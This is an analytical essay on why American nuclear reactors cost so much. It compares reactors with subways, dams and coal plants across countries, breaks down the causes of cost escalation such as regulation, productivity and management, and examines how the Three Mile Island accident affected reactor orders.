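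Subways are more like reactors than highways are. A subway is a single expensive project that combines heavy civil engineering with complicated equipment, and a public agency or large company has to manage it for years. The Transit Costs Project, a research group at New York University, has collected subway costs from around the world. Its final report ranked the United States sixth most expensive of 59 countries for urban rail, although only 37 percent of its track was in tunnels, which cost far more to build than surface track. The five more expensive countries were all putting more than 65 percent of their track underground.

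The Eno Center for Transportation, a Washington think tank, judged American rail more favorably, finding that the average American project cost $107 million per kilometer, about 22 percent less than comparable projects abroad, according to Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2020). But that average leaves out two very expensive New York projects, and Eno also found that American costs rose quickly once a line went underground. The two groups' findings are compatible if American costs are high mainly for tunnels and underground stations, the most complicated parts to build.

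*Why and How to Reduce Construction Costs* (Chitti, Ensari and colleagues, 2023), a presentation by the same New York University group, shows that costs vary mostly by country. Subways cost about $150 million to $200 million per kilometer in Southern Europe, $250 million to $350 million in France, Germany and China, more than $600 million in English-speaking countries, and more than $2 billion in New York. Chitti and colleagues attribute the differences almost entirely to institutions, since some of the cheapest countries tunnel through earthquake zones and ancient ruins.

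The Transit Costs Project broke down the cost of the first phase of New York's Second Avenue Subway, which was 8 to 12 times that of a typical line in the group's low-cost cases in Italy, Sweden and Turkey. Oversized stations roughly doubled the cost. Nonstandard equipment and finishes also multiplied it by 1.35, high labor costs by 1.5, contracting practices by 1.85, and design and management fees by 1.2. Together these factors multiplied the cost by a little over nine. Most of the extra labor cost came from too many workers and supervisors, and higher pay accounted for at most a quarter.

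Lawsuits and environmental reviews are not among the five factors, and the group thinks agencies could fix most of the problems without major legal changes. Weak general building capacity therefore involves at least two separate problems. The highway studies suggest that residents gained the power to demand expensive changes, and the subway study mainly describes public agencies that manage contractors badly.

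The problems also began at different times. By the 1930s New York was already paying about $180 million per kilometer of subway in today's money, while Paris and London paid about $40 million. London's costs rose above those of other countries only between the 1970s and the 1990s. New York could not build subways or stations cheaply during the decades when American utilities were building reactors cheaply, so expensive subways do not necessarily lead to expensive power plants.

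If general building capacity explains reactor costs, countries with cheap subways should also have cheap reactors. The table compares construction costs in four countries, using figures from different years.

| Country | Subway cost per kilometer | Reactor cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Consistently low | About $2,800 for recent reactors |
| France | $250–350 million | About $9,800 for Flamanville 3 (2010 dollars) |
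| Britain | Over $600 million | £14,100 for Hinkley Point C |
| United States | Over $600 million | About $10,800 for Vogtle 3 and 4 |

The Flamanville figure comes from Silicon Continent's *European nuclear could be cheap*. The figure for Hinkley Point C, a plant under construction in southwest England, comes from Renew Extra Weekly's *Britain Remade but mostly with nuclear* (2025). The second article quotes a report by Britain Remade, a campaign group that favors more building. According to that report, British reactors cost about six times as much per kilowatt as South Korean ones. Utility Week reported that in the group's earlier comparison of 16 countries, only the United States built reactors at a higher cost than Britain.

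South Korea and the United States fit the building-capacity explanation well. Transit Costs Project's *What the data is telling us*, updated in 2026, lists South Korea with Spain and Turkey among the countries that have consistently built at lower cost. If South Korean subways cost about as much as Southern Europe's, then English-speaking countries pay at least three or four times as much per kilometer. Vogtle cost nearly four times as much per kilowatt as a recent South Korean reactor. The gap is then about the same for subways as for reactors, which leaves almost no extra reactor cost for fear to explain. If the comparison used New York, the gap would be much larger for subways than for reactors, because a subway there costs 20 times as much per kilometer as in Seoul, according to the Marron Institute's *Launch of Transit Costs Project Website*.

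Britain's costs exceed South Korea's by a wider margin for reactors than for subways. If Britain pays six times South Korea's price for a reactor and three or four times its price for a subway, the ratio for reactors is 1.5 to 2 times the ratio for subways. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and says its system of regulation and delivery is failing. It also notes large overruns in military nuclear programs, which suggests that opposition to power stations is not the whole problem.

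France doesn't fit the pattern well. It builds subways for about half the price that English-speaking countries pay, yet Flamanville 3 cost about as much as Vogtle. China pays about as much as France for a subway but only about a fifth as much for a reactor. The Transit Costs Project also counts Helsinki among its low-cost cities, but Finland's Olkiluoto 3 cost about $6,600 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. The relative cost of reactors and subways thus varies a lot between countries, which could be a sign of dread aimed at nuclear power in particular. But both European plants were the first of a new design in their countries, and Silicon Continent puts their cost at two to four times that of the standardized French reactors of the 1970s and 1980s. The French and Finnish reactor builders had probably lost specialized skills that subway builders in their countries never needed.

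Four countries are too few to establish a general pattern. Even if subway and reactor costs were unrelated, the four countries would fall in the same order on both lists one time in 24. More countries have built both subways and high-speed railways, and those with expensive subways tend to have expensive high-speed lines too, according to Pedestrian Observations, a transit blog. Both are expensive in Britain, the Netherlands and Taiwan, and both are very cheap in Spain. Italy, however, has cheap subways and expensive high-speed lines. So a country's ability to build carries over only partly from one kind of project to another, even when the projects are similar.

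### Overruns by type of project

Data on cost overruns cover many more kinds of project than data on costs, because a percentage means the same thing for a dam as for a power line. *Risk, innovation, electricity infrastructure and construction cost overruns* (Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent, 2014) covers 401 electricity projects, including 180 reactors and 50 transmission lines. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large projects, and the journalist Dan Gardner give similar figures from a separate database in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023).

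| Type of project | Average overrun, Sovacool and colleagues | Average overrun, Flyvbjerg and Gardner |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 117% | 120% |
| Large dams | 71% | 75% |
| Coal, oil and gas plants | 13% | 16% |
| Wind farms | 8% | 13% |
| Transmission lines | 8% | 8% |
| Solar farms | 1% | 1% |

In 2025, Sovacool and other colleagues published a larger dataset covering 662 energy projects in 83 countries. Reactors again did badly, with an average cost overrun of about 103 percent, while solar farms and transmission lines did best. The largest projects were also more likely to exceed their budgets.

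Dams are the most important comparison because few people fear them as they fear radiation, though some hate them, especially those whose homes a reservoir would flood. Yet the average dam in the 2014 data cost 1.71 times its estimate and the average reactor 2.17 times, a ratio only 27 percent higher. If any enormous project that engineers must design for a particular site tends to overrun as much as dams do, fear isn't needed to explain most of the reactors' overrun.

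Size and one-off design would also explain the bottom of the table. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical factory-made panels, so a crew that installs the first hundred badly can do the rest better. A dam has to fit its valley, and its builders often discover the condition of the rock only after they start digging. Reactors resemble dams in this respect, especially where every utility ordered a different design.

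But an overrun measures bad forecasting as well as high cost. Suppose one country estimates a reactor at $2,000 per kilowatt and spends $4,000, while another estimates $9,000 and spends $9,900. The first has an overrun of 100 percent and the second only 10 percent, though the second reactor cost more than twice as much. China's Sanmen plant overran badly and was still far cheaper than Vogtle. Promoters of big projects also have a reason to underestimate costs, since an honest figure might lose them the approval.

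Overrun figures also leave out most of what happens before a project is approved. Transmission lines have one of the best records in the table, although American developers can spend years getting permission to build one. If opposition kills a project at that stage, there is no overrun to record. The small overruns for transmission lines therefore suggest that crews can build approved lines on budget, but they don't measure whether a country can get a line approved.

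The data have errors too. Benson (2019), in *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*, reused the 2014 dataset and could not confirm that two of its fossil-fuel plants existed.

### Coal plants as a control

Coal plants are probably the best American comparison for reactors. The same utilities built both in the 1960s and 1970s, often with the same engineering firms and construction unions, and both kinds of plant boil water to drive a steam turbine. Many leading environmentalists of the time preferred coal to nuclear power, at least for a transitional period.

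*Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), by the energy analyst Charles Komanoff, compares reactors with coal plants. Between 1971 and 1978, the cost per kilowatt of a new coal plant rose 68 percent after inflation, and that of a new reactor rose 142 percent. The two cost nearly the same at the start, but by the end reactors cost about 50 percent more. If the cost of any large power plant rose as much as that of coal plants, this general rise accounts for 59 percent of the reactors' increase on a logarithmic scale, and causes specific to reactors made them a further 44 percent more expensive.

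Those reasons may include more fear than the 44 percent suggests, because regulators were also requiring utilities to cut air pollution from coal plants. Komanoff attributed most of the rise in coal costs to the equipment this required. The largest item was the scrubber, which removes sulfur dioxide from the smoke. In Benson's analysis of Komanoff's coal plants, those built with sulfur controls cost about 43 percent more than the others (a difference of 0.359 in log cost). Public worry about smoke therefore raised the cost of coal plants, much as worry about accidents raised the cost of reactors. Subtracting the coal increase from the reactor increase was meant to remove only the effect of poor construction, but it also removes some of the effect of public concern.

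In *The Effects of Technological Change, Experience, and Environmental Regulation on the Construction Cost of Coal-Burning Generating Units*, Joskow and Rose (1985) studied 411 coal units that began operating between 1960 and 1980. After they adjusted for size, technology, the builders' experience, the price of labor and materials, and whether a unit had a scrubber or cooling tower, costs still rose substantially during the 1970s. Some of this increase may reflect environmental requirements too small or scattered to appear in their data, but falling productivity on building sites would produce the same result. Either way, fear of radiation does not explain why coal plants became more expensive.

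Komanoff's comparison ends just before reactors became most expensive. His coal plants were all finished before 1978, but many of the reactors that utilities had begun by then were not finished until the late 1980s. Reactors still under construction when the Three Mile Island accident happened cost far more than earlier ones. Coal plants had no such accident, so the cost increase specific to reactors was probably much larger in the 1980s than in the 1970s.

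### Local power and the cost of different plants

In 2019, three years before *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Benson wrote a working paper that asked whether local governments also delay other kinds of power plant and raise their cost. Benson argued that the people near a plant bear most of the risk and disruption, while the benefits are spread thinly over everyone who uses the electricity. Neighbors who object would normally have to organize and lobby the national government. They don't need to if their local government has real power, because its politicians need their votes and can delay the plant or demand changes to its design.

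Benson compiled data on 1,340 plants of all types and compared their costs with each country's score on a standard measure of democracy and on an index of how much power regional governments have over their own affairs. The index ranges from 0 to about 24 in the data. If local opposition matters, regional power should raise the cost of plants that neighbors dislike, especially in democracies, where neighbors can vote. Regional power should have less effect on the cost of plants that few people mind.

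The table gives the results for the most democratic countries. Each coefficient is the change in the logarithm of cost for one extra point on the index of regional power. One standard deviation of the index is 7.15 points. For reactors, 0.041 × 7.15 is 0.293, and *e*^0.293 is 1.34, so a country one standard deviation more decentralized pays about 34 percent more.

| Type of plant | Coefficient (standard error) | Effect of one standard deviation on cost |
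|---|---|---|
| Hydroelectric | 0.054 (0.018) | +47% |
| Nuclear | 0.041 (0.018) | +34% |
| Coal | 0.028 (0.011) | +22% |
| Oil and gas | −0.005 (0.007) | −4% |
| Wind and solar | −0.018 (0.007) | −12% |

Reactors don't stand apart from all other projects, as they would if dread were aimed at them specifically. The estimate for dams is higher than the one for reactors. The estimate for coal plants is 0.013 lower, but if the two estimates are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.021, so it could easily be chance. The difference between reactors and oil and gas plants is 0.046, with a standard error of about 0.019, which is harder to dismiss as chance. The real division seems to be between large, disruptive plants and all others.

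Local opposition could produce that division, since neighbors have reasons to object to a reservoir or a coal plant. Benson also suggests that decentralized countries may be bad at managing complicated projects, perhaps because too many agencies share the responsibility. That would make reactors, coal plants and dams cost more even without local opposition. It would matter less for gas turbines, wind turbines and solar panels, which come largely finished from a factory.

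Wind and solar farms do not fit either explanation. In the most democratic countries, greater regional power is associated with slightly lower costs. In countries four points lower on the democracy scale, a one-standard-deviation increase in regional power is associated with costs about 2.7 times as high. Benson has no explanation for this and thinks it needs checking in a larger dataset.

The construction times are another reason for caution. For coal plants in the most democratic countries, the coefficient on lead time is 0.203, which would mean that construction takes more than four times as long when regional power is one standard deviation higher. An effect that large is hard to believe, and most of the coal plants with known construction times were in the United States or South Korea, so the estimate may reflect little more than the many differences between those two countries.

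Apart from the reactors, the plants are convenience samples that Benson took from earlier studies and public sources. Many of the costs come from a website that volunteers edit and probably include interest, which adds more to the cost of slow projects. Benson adjusted for the source of each figure, but this corrects only for the average difference between sources, so slow projects would still look too expensive.

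To avoid comparing whole countries, Benson also compared American states, using 116 coal plants and about as many reactors that utilities began in the 1960s and 1970s. The states shared national regulators and manufacturers but differed in their politics. Reactors cost about 21 percent more in a state whose policies were one standard deviation more liberal (0.187 in log cost, with a standard error of 0.060). For coal plants, the estimated increase was about 3 percent (0.032, with a standard error of 0.106).

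Benson concludes that state politics affected the cost of reactors but not of coal plants. The coal estimate is too imprecise to establish that difference, since the true effect of being in a liberal state could be anywhere from a 16 percent reduction in cost to a 27 percent increase, a range that includes the 21 percent increase estimated for reactors. The estimates do seem to fit the idea that people dreaded reactors in particular, because liberal states paid more for reactors but apparently little extra for coal plants.

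The claim that politics mattered more for reactors depends on the difference between the two estimates, which is 0.187 − 0.032, or 0.155. If the estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 0.060² + 0.106², or about 0.122, so the difference is only 1.3 standard errors from zero. A gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in five even if politics affected both kinds of plant equally. The estimates may not be independent, because they come from many of the same states. If their errors are positively correlated, the standard error is smaller, but the correlation would have to be about two-thirds for the difference to reach the usual level of statistical significance.

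Benson tried three other measures of state politics. Of these, the liberalism of a state's citizens showed the clearest difference between the two kinds of plant, about two standard errors, which just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. For the share of people who wanted more environmental spending, the difference was only about 1.1 standard errors. The number of environmental groups in a state had no clear association with the cost of either kind of plant. One borderline result out of four is weak support for the idea that liberal politics raised the cost of reactors in particular.

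Liberal states also tend to have big cities and high prices, which could make any construction more expensive. Adjusting for each state's price level barely changed the size of Benson's estimates, but it left many of them only marginally significant. Here too, Benson had no direct measure of opposition to each plant. Two reactors begun in the same state in the same year have the same political scores in the analysis, even if only one of them drew large protests.

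## What drove up the cost of American reactors

The comparisons so far use a single figure for a reactor's cost. Engineers' accounts break that figure down, showing which expenses grew and sometimes why.

### Direct and indirect costs

Direct costs are the concrete, steel and equipment in the plant and the wages of the craft workers who install them. Indirect costs are for supporting work such as engineering, supervision, quality checks and temporary buildings. *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (Institute for Progress (IFP), 2023) reproduces a 1980 federal cost breakdown for a typical large plant. About a third of the cost was indirect, and the engineering design alone cost nearly as much as the reactor.

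According to an engineering firm's estimates in the same article, labor costs rose 18.7 percent a year between 1976 and 1988, and material costs rose 7.7 percent. At those rates, labor costs grew nearly eightfold over the 12 years and material costs 2.4-fold, while prices in general roughly doubled. More than half of the labor cost went to engineers, supervisors, inspectors and other professionals.

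In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues used a Department of Energy database that split the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts. They calculated each account's share of the plant's total cost increase between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs made up 72 percent of the increase. The main items were head-office engineering, on-site supervision, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes.

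The plant was the same Westinghouse model throughout, so a new reactor design can't explain the increase. In 1988 the database's compilers listed several explanations, including the spread of safety rules, hasty reactions to those rules by owners and designers, rework, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. They did not estimate how much each contributed. The 72 percent figure therefore shows what utilities spent the extra money on, but not why costs rose.

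Building more plants did not lower costs either. Across 107 American plants, costs more than doubled each time the industry's total capacity doubled. In three of the four most common designs, the first plant was the cheapest. Plants with the same reactor still differed in other ways, which fits the earlier finding that savings appeared only when the same firm built the same plant again.

### One building in detail

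To look for causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. For each material, their model is roughly

cost = volume × (material price + hourly wage ÷ volume placed per hour)

If crews place concrete half as fast, the labor cost of each cubic meter doubles.

The researchers then used logarithms to divide the cost increase among the variables. Suppose the cost of the steel in a building triples from $100 to $300 because builders use twice as much of it and its price rises by half. The logarithm of 2 is 63 percent of the logarithm of 3, so the extra steel accounts for $126 of the $200 increase and the higher price for $74.

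Between 1976 and 1987, the containment building's dimensions did not change, and its cost rose mainly because workers placed 40 percent less steel and 50 percent less concrete per hour. Most of the increase came after 1987, when Westinghouse developed the AP1000, the model at Vogtle. Its emergency cooling relies on natural air flow, so Westinghouse separated the steel shell from the concrete around it and had to make the shell five times as thick to stand alone.

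Eash-Gates and colleagues used patents, journal papers and their own engineering judgment to link each variable to a human activity. They attribute about 30 percent of the cost increase to safety inspectors and procedures interfering with work on site, roughly another 30 percent to design and development, and the remaining 40 percent or so to worsening performance by crews and sites. They could not separate safety from other aims in the design work, and they think rules may have contributed indirectly to the worsening performance.

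The 30 percent figure is for the building alone, whose direct cost was only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, so it may not hold for the rest of the plant. IFP nevertheless uses it to say that regulation caused at least 30 percent of the increase in the whole plant's cost between 1976 and 1988.

### Lost hours

Productivity on nuclear sites fell five to six times as fast as in the construction industry as a whole, with a sharp drop between 1979 and 1980. Productivity was no better when building resumed. Crews at Vogtle and at V.C. Summer, a South Carolina project abandoned in 2017, placed steel three to four times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assumed, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly.

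A 1980 survey asked craft workers at 11 nuclear sites how they lost time. The table uses figures from IFP and from *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026).

| Reason for lost time | Hours per worker per week |
|---|---|
| Waiting for materials | 6.8 |
| Redoing work | 5.75 |
| Overcrowded work areas | 4.6 |
| Waiting for tools | 4.3 |
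| Coordinating with other crews | 3.5 |
| Waiting for inspections | 2.6 |
| Getting instructions | 2.3 |

Surveyed workers lost about 30 hours of a 40-hour week. Waiting for inspections, the item most directly connected to regulation, accounted for only about 9 percent of the lost time. Waiting for tools looks like ordinary bad management, but missing materials and overcrowded rooms could result from either bad management or a rule change, and the survey results can't be used to separate these causes.

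### How a rule becomes a cost

A rule introduced before construction adds the price of whatever it requires, but the same rule costs far more once building has begun. IFP gives the example of a pipe that has to run through a beam. An engineer can easily allow for the pipe on paper, but once the beam is in place, engineers must decide whether to cut a hole, strengthen the beam or reroute the pipe, and other crews may have to stop while they decide. Contractors who can't predict the amount of work also want cost-plus contracts, which pay their expenses plus a fee and give them little reason to economize.

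Delay then adds interest. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that interest made up about 35 percent of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and 65 percent for those begun in the mid-1970s. At those shares, a later plant with the same construction cost as an earlier one would have cost 86 percent more in total. High interest rates were partly responsible, so rule changes don't explain the whole increase.

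In one well-documented change after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required new reactors to withstand the impact of an airliner. Westinghouse had to redesign the AP1000's containment building in 2009, seven years after applying for approval of the reactor. IFP notes that the redesign has been partly blamed for delays and higher costs at Vogtle and V.C. Summer. By 2012, before any nuclear-grade concrete had been poured at Vogtle, its owners and contractors were in an $800 million dispute over late regulatory approvals, according to Forsyth and colleagues. That figure indicates how much delay can cost, but it doesn't measure the cost of the aircraft rule.

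Rules also raise costs through paperwork. At Diablo Canyon, builders recorded the location of every foot of safety-related wire, the reel it came from and the names of the crew that installed it. A supplier told Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that a $300 valve cost $4,000 with nuclear certification, according to the office's *Survival of the Nuclear Industry in the United States and Abroad* (1984). Suppliers said that even the Navy's nuclear program did not require such detailed records. IFP cites an estimate that quality control accounts for 23 percent of the cost of concrete in a nuclear plant and 41 percent of the cost of structural steel.

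### The radiation dose rule

Critics of American regulation often single out the rule that operators must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", known as ALARA, even when doses are already below the legal limit. The rule rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is safe. Under that assumption, every reduction has some benefit, so critics argue that regulators can always demand another one, which keeps nuclear power from becoming cheap.

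President Trump took up this argument in a 2025 executive order. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order says the ALARA rule makes plants protect people from radiation below natural levels. In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping ALARA while keeping the dose limits (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). The Energy Department had already dropped the rule for its own facilities.

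Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) defend both the rule and the model in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, which criticizes the AI industry. They emphasize the word "reasonably", which means operators must weigh each dose reduction against its cost and feasibility, and need not pay for one that achieves too little. They also point out that some studies find low doses more dangerous than the model assumes, while others find them harmless. International radiation bodies have considered the alternatives and kept the model because there is too little human evidence at low doses to support a threshold. Guerra and Khlaaf accept that some operators may reduce doses further than the rule requires, or be overly cautious to win approval, but think regulators should correct those practices and keep the rule.

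This is a good defense of the rule as written, but it doesn't show that inspectors applied it sensibly on construction sites. The stronger reason to doubt that ALARA explains American costs is that every other country has adopted it too, including those that build reactors cheaply. The U.S. Navy has also adopted it, and still cut the cost of a Virginia-class nuclear submarine from about $2.8 billion to less than $2 billion, in 2004 dollars, as its builders gained experience.

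The expected savings from dropping the rule are also small. The NRC estimates that its whole package of changes would save industry about $9.5 million a year across all licensees, including hospitals. At the 7 percent discount rate the agency used, a permanent saving of that size is worth about $136 million, or 0.4 percent of what Vogtle cost. The estimate may miss savings on future reactors, whose designers could use less shielding or get approval faster. It also doesn't measure how much the rule added to the cost of plants built in the 1970s.

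### Where the rules came from

The number of federal guides on acceptable reactor design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to a 1981 book by Komanoff that IFP quotes. The industry's trade group estimated that the changes of the 1970s doubled the materials, equipment and labor needed per unit of capacity and tripled the design work. A 1980 study that IFP cites attributes a 176 percent increase in plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to regulation. Kemp and Van Doren report a 190 percent increase for plants finished before Three Mile Island. If the two figures are comparable, regulation would account for nearly all of the increase in those years.

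Many of these rules followed from discoveries about how reactors could fail. Designers had not considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant at Bodega Bay, near California's San Andreas fault, and they had no tornado standard until someone applied to build where tornadoes were common. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables while using a candle to look for air leaks, and the fire disabled emergency cooling equipment. Builders then had to keep main and backup systems farther apart or put barriers between them. Utilities had ordered many large reactors in the 1960s, before the industry had much experience running them, so the industry often learned such lessons when dozens of plants were half built.

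The courts added requirements that had little to do with reactor safety. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had to review the environmental effects of the plants it licensed. IFP counts the ruling among the reasons construction took longer. The court applied the same environmental law that highway opponents used, and one of the main environmental concerns about reactors at the time was their discharge of warm water, which coal plants also produce. The case is therefore better evidence that opponents had gained new ways to block large projects of all kinds than that people dreaded nuclear power.

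Fear played a clearer role when the NRC tried to loosen a rule. It proposed to stop regulating materials that would expose a person to no more than one millirem a year, less than 1 percent of an average American's annual dose. Activists, the press and Congress protested, five states banned the waste from their landfills, and the agency suspended the policy. This is an example of a regulatory ratchet, but it concerned waste and added nothing to the cost of building reactors.

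Fear and engineering are hard to separate because fear also led to research that found a real danger. Guerra and Khlaaf recount how fallout from weapons tests turned people against radiation from any source. To restore confidence in nuclear power, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission ordered two large safety studies. The second, published in 1975, identified the type of accident that later happened at Three Mile Island as one of the most likely.

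### Who caused the overruns

Forsyth and colleagues tried to divide the blame among the companies and agencies involved. They began by comparing two model plants from the Department of Energy database, both entering service in 1987. The typical plant cost $2.53 billion before interest and took 98 months. The other, based on a small group of better-run projects, cost $1.46 billion and took 72 months. Both had the same federal regulator, yet the typical plant cost 74 percent more. Indirect costs made up about three-quarters of the gap, almost the same as their share of the cost increase since 1976. Good managers could apparently avoid much of the expense that rules seemed to impose, although their plants may simply have been at a convenient stage when the rules changed.

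With interest at 4 percent, the gap is $1.31 billion. Forsyth and colleagues used equations for rework, low productivity and late deliveries to estimate who caused it.

| Group | Share of the overrun |
|---|---|
| Designers and managers, including the reactor vendor | 40.6% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% |
| Regulator | 22.2% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% |

The regulator's share is largely an assumption. Forsyth and colleagues chose a skill level for the designers and builders, calculated how much rework their mistakes would cause, and attributed the rest to designs that were incomplete when construction began. They blamed the regulator for all of the rework from incomplete designs, because the NRC often ordered design changes in those years. This step alone produces about 17 of the regulator's 22 percentage points. If the builders were only moderately skilled, instead of somewhat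 better as the calculation assumes, the regulator's share of rework falls from 36 percent to about 15 percent under the same equations.

The table does not include owners, although they choose the contractors and decide when to start building. Forsyth and colleagues cite a 1980s federal study that found construction cost 35 percent less when the owner managed it directly. They recommend that owners supervise more closely, and they call their own model a stylized exercise.

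### Vogtle under a calmer regulator

Utilities in the 1970s could start building with a preliminary design and applied for an operating license only when the plant was finished, so regulators could impose new requirements at any stage. Vogtle's owners received a single license to build and operate two reactors of an approved design. Those reactors were not much cheaper, which suggests that unstable rules were not the main problem.

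Instead they cost about $15,700 per kilowatt including interest, according to Pielke. Subtracting the overnight cost of $10,800 given earlier gives roughly $4,900 for interest and other financing. Forsyth and colleagues put the owners' own expenses at about 14 percent of the overnight cost, or $1,500, which leaves some $9,300 for design, equipment and construction. This breakdown is approximate because the figures come from different sources and use dollars of different years.

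In 2020 and 2021, crews at Vogtle spent 1.3 to 1.4 hours on work that planners had expected to take one hour. Badly placed reinforcing steel caused a six-month delay, and one contractor was unprepared for nuclear work. The AP1000's compact layout made some parts difficult or impossible to install, and factory-made modules arrived late and out of specification. None of these problems began with public protest, but the new licensing system made them worse because any change to the approved design needed several more approvals. At V.C. Summer, some instruction packages for concrete work contained twice as many pages of design changes as pages of drawings.

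In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment predicted that specialized suppliers would disappear without new orders, with perhaps a third of them remaining after five years. But it expected most construction and management skills to survive, because firms would keep using them on other large projects. Vogtle's trouble with concrete and reinforcing steel suggests either that those general skills had also declined, or that nuclear standards had turned an ordinary job into a specialized one.

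### How much could be dread

None of these studies measures public fear, so they can only set bounds on its share of the cost increase. If fear caused all the safety enforcement on site, it would account for about 30 percent of the increase in the cost of the containment building. If regulators would have introduced half of those measures anyway, after fires and design errors, its share would fall to 15 percent. Fear could also have contributed to the redesigns and the falling productivity, so its total share could exceed 30 percent. For the early 1970s, the 1980 study's estimate is consistent with a much larger share.

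Productivity fell five to six times as fast on nuclear sites as elsewhere in American construction. The industry's general decline therefore accounts for at most a fifth of the productivity loss on nuclear sites, which is less than the coal comparison suggested.

More than half of the increase in the containment building's cost has no firmly established cause. Much of it probably came from poor management specific to reactor projects, including unfinished designs and crews left waiting for materials. Constant rule changes made those projects harder to manage, but the better-run plants of 1987 cost far less under the same regulator. Much of the extra cost therefore arose only when a utility handled a new rule badly.

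## Reactor building after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

A reactor accident can frighten the public within days, but it doesn't change how many welders a country has, how its courts work or how well its utilities manage contractors. Accidents are therefore natural experiments, events outside researchers' control that change one suspected cause but not the others. If fear stops reactor building, utilities should start fewer reactors soon after an accident but as many dams and coal plants as before.

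The test is harder to run in practice. Reactors open many years after the decision to build them, so data on openings can mislead. Each of the three accidents also coincided with an economic shock that could have stopped reactor building by itself.

### American orders and Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, operators misread what was happening, and about half of a reactor's core melted. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) reports that the accident exposed people living within 16 kilometers to about 4 percent of the radiation they would normally receive in a year, and that no study had found any effect on their health. The accident still got enormous news coverage, and many people date the decline of American nuclear power from it.

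Orders had collapsed four years earlier. The table uses figures from the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders canceled | Full operating licenses issued | Operable reactors at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 6 | 27 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 15 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 15 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 2 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 63 |
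| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 4 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 2 | 71 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 75 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 4 | 78 |
| 1983 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 81 |
| 1984 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 87 |
| 1985–86 | 0 | 4 | 14 | 101 |
| 1987–90 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 112 |

Utilities ordered 108 reactors from 1972 to 1974 and only 13 in the next four years. By the end of 1978 they had canceled 53 reactors, or 43 percent of all the cancellations through 2003. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, similarly find that 40 percent of the cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident.

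*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (2011), an earlier article by the same two researchers, Koomey and Hultman, explains the reasons in more detail. Electricity demand had been growing about 7 percent a year, fast enough to double in ten years. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth fell to around 3 percent, which raises demand by only a third in ten years. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20 percent more generating capacity than they need at peak demand. The surplus reached 35 percent in 1975 and stayed between 30 and 41 percent through 1984. According to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016), the government still projected in 1974 that the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016, but about 500 would have been enough to meet average demand that year.

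Utilities canceled a larger share of their reactors after the Three Mile Island accident. From 1975 to 1978 they canceled about nine a year, or about 6 percent of the reactors on order or under construction. From 1979 to 1984 they canceled ten a year, but they had fewer left to cancel, so the share rose to about 11 percent a year. At the earlier percentage, they would have canceled about 34 reactors from 1979 to 1984 instead of 60. If the accident caused the whole increase, it accounts for about 26 cancellations. It probably caused fewer, because interest rates also peaked at around 20 percent in those years.

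Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, think the accident did far more damage. They point out that between 1980 and 1984 utilities canceled 32 reactors already under construction, compared with only three before the accident. Giving up a half-built plant means writing off the money already spent on it, so this is a sign of serious trouble. But utilities had already dropped many plants that existed only on paper, so a larger share of the remaining ones were under construction.

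Poberejsky and Gex also estimate that the United States would have about 200 more reactors today without the accident. They use a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries chosen to resemble the United States before 1979, and attribute the later gap between the two to the accident. The order figures make that estimate hard to believe. At the end of 1978, the country had 70 operable reactors and another 125 on order or under construction. If utilities had finished them all and closed none, the country would have had 195, or 91 more than in 2003. The rest of the 200 would have had to come from new orders, which had almost stopped before the accident. A synthetic control can't separate the effect of the accident from that of the earlier slump in orders unless the comparison countries had a similar slump.

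The Three Mile Island accident did cause delays. President Carter wanted faster licensing in March 1979, but by April he was calling nuclear power a last resort. His commission of inquiry recommended postponing new operating licenses, and the NRC issued none in 1979 and two in 1980. But the pause was short, and the NRC licensed 51 reactors between 1980 and 1996.

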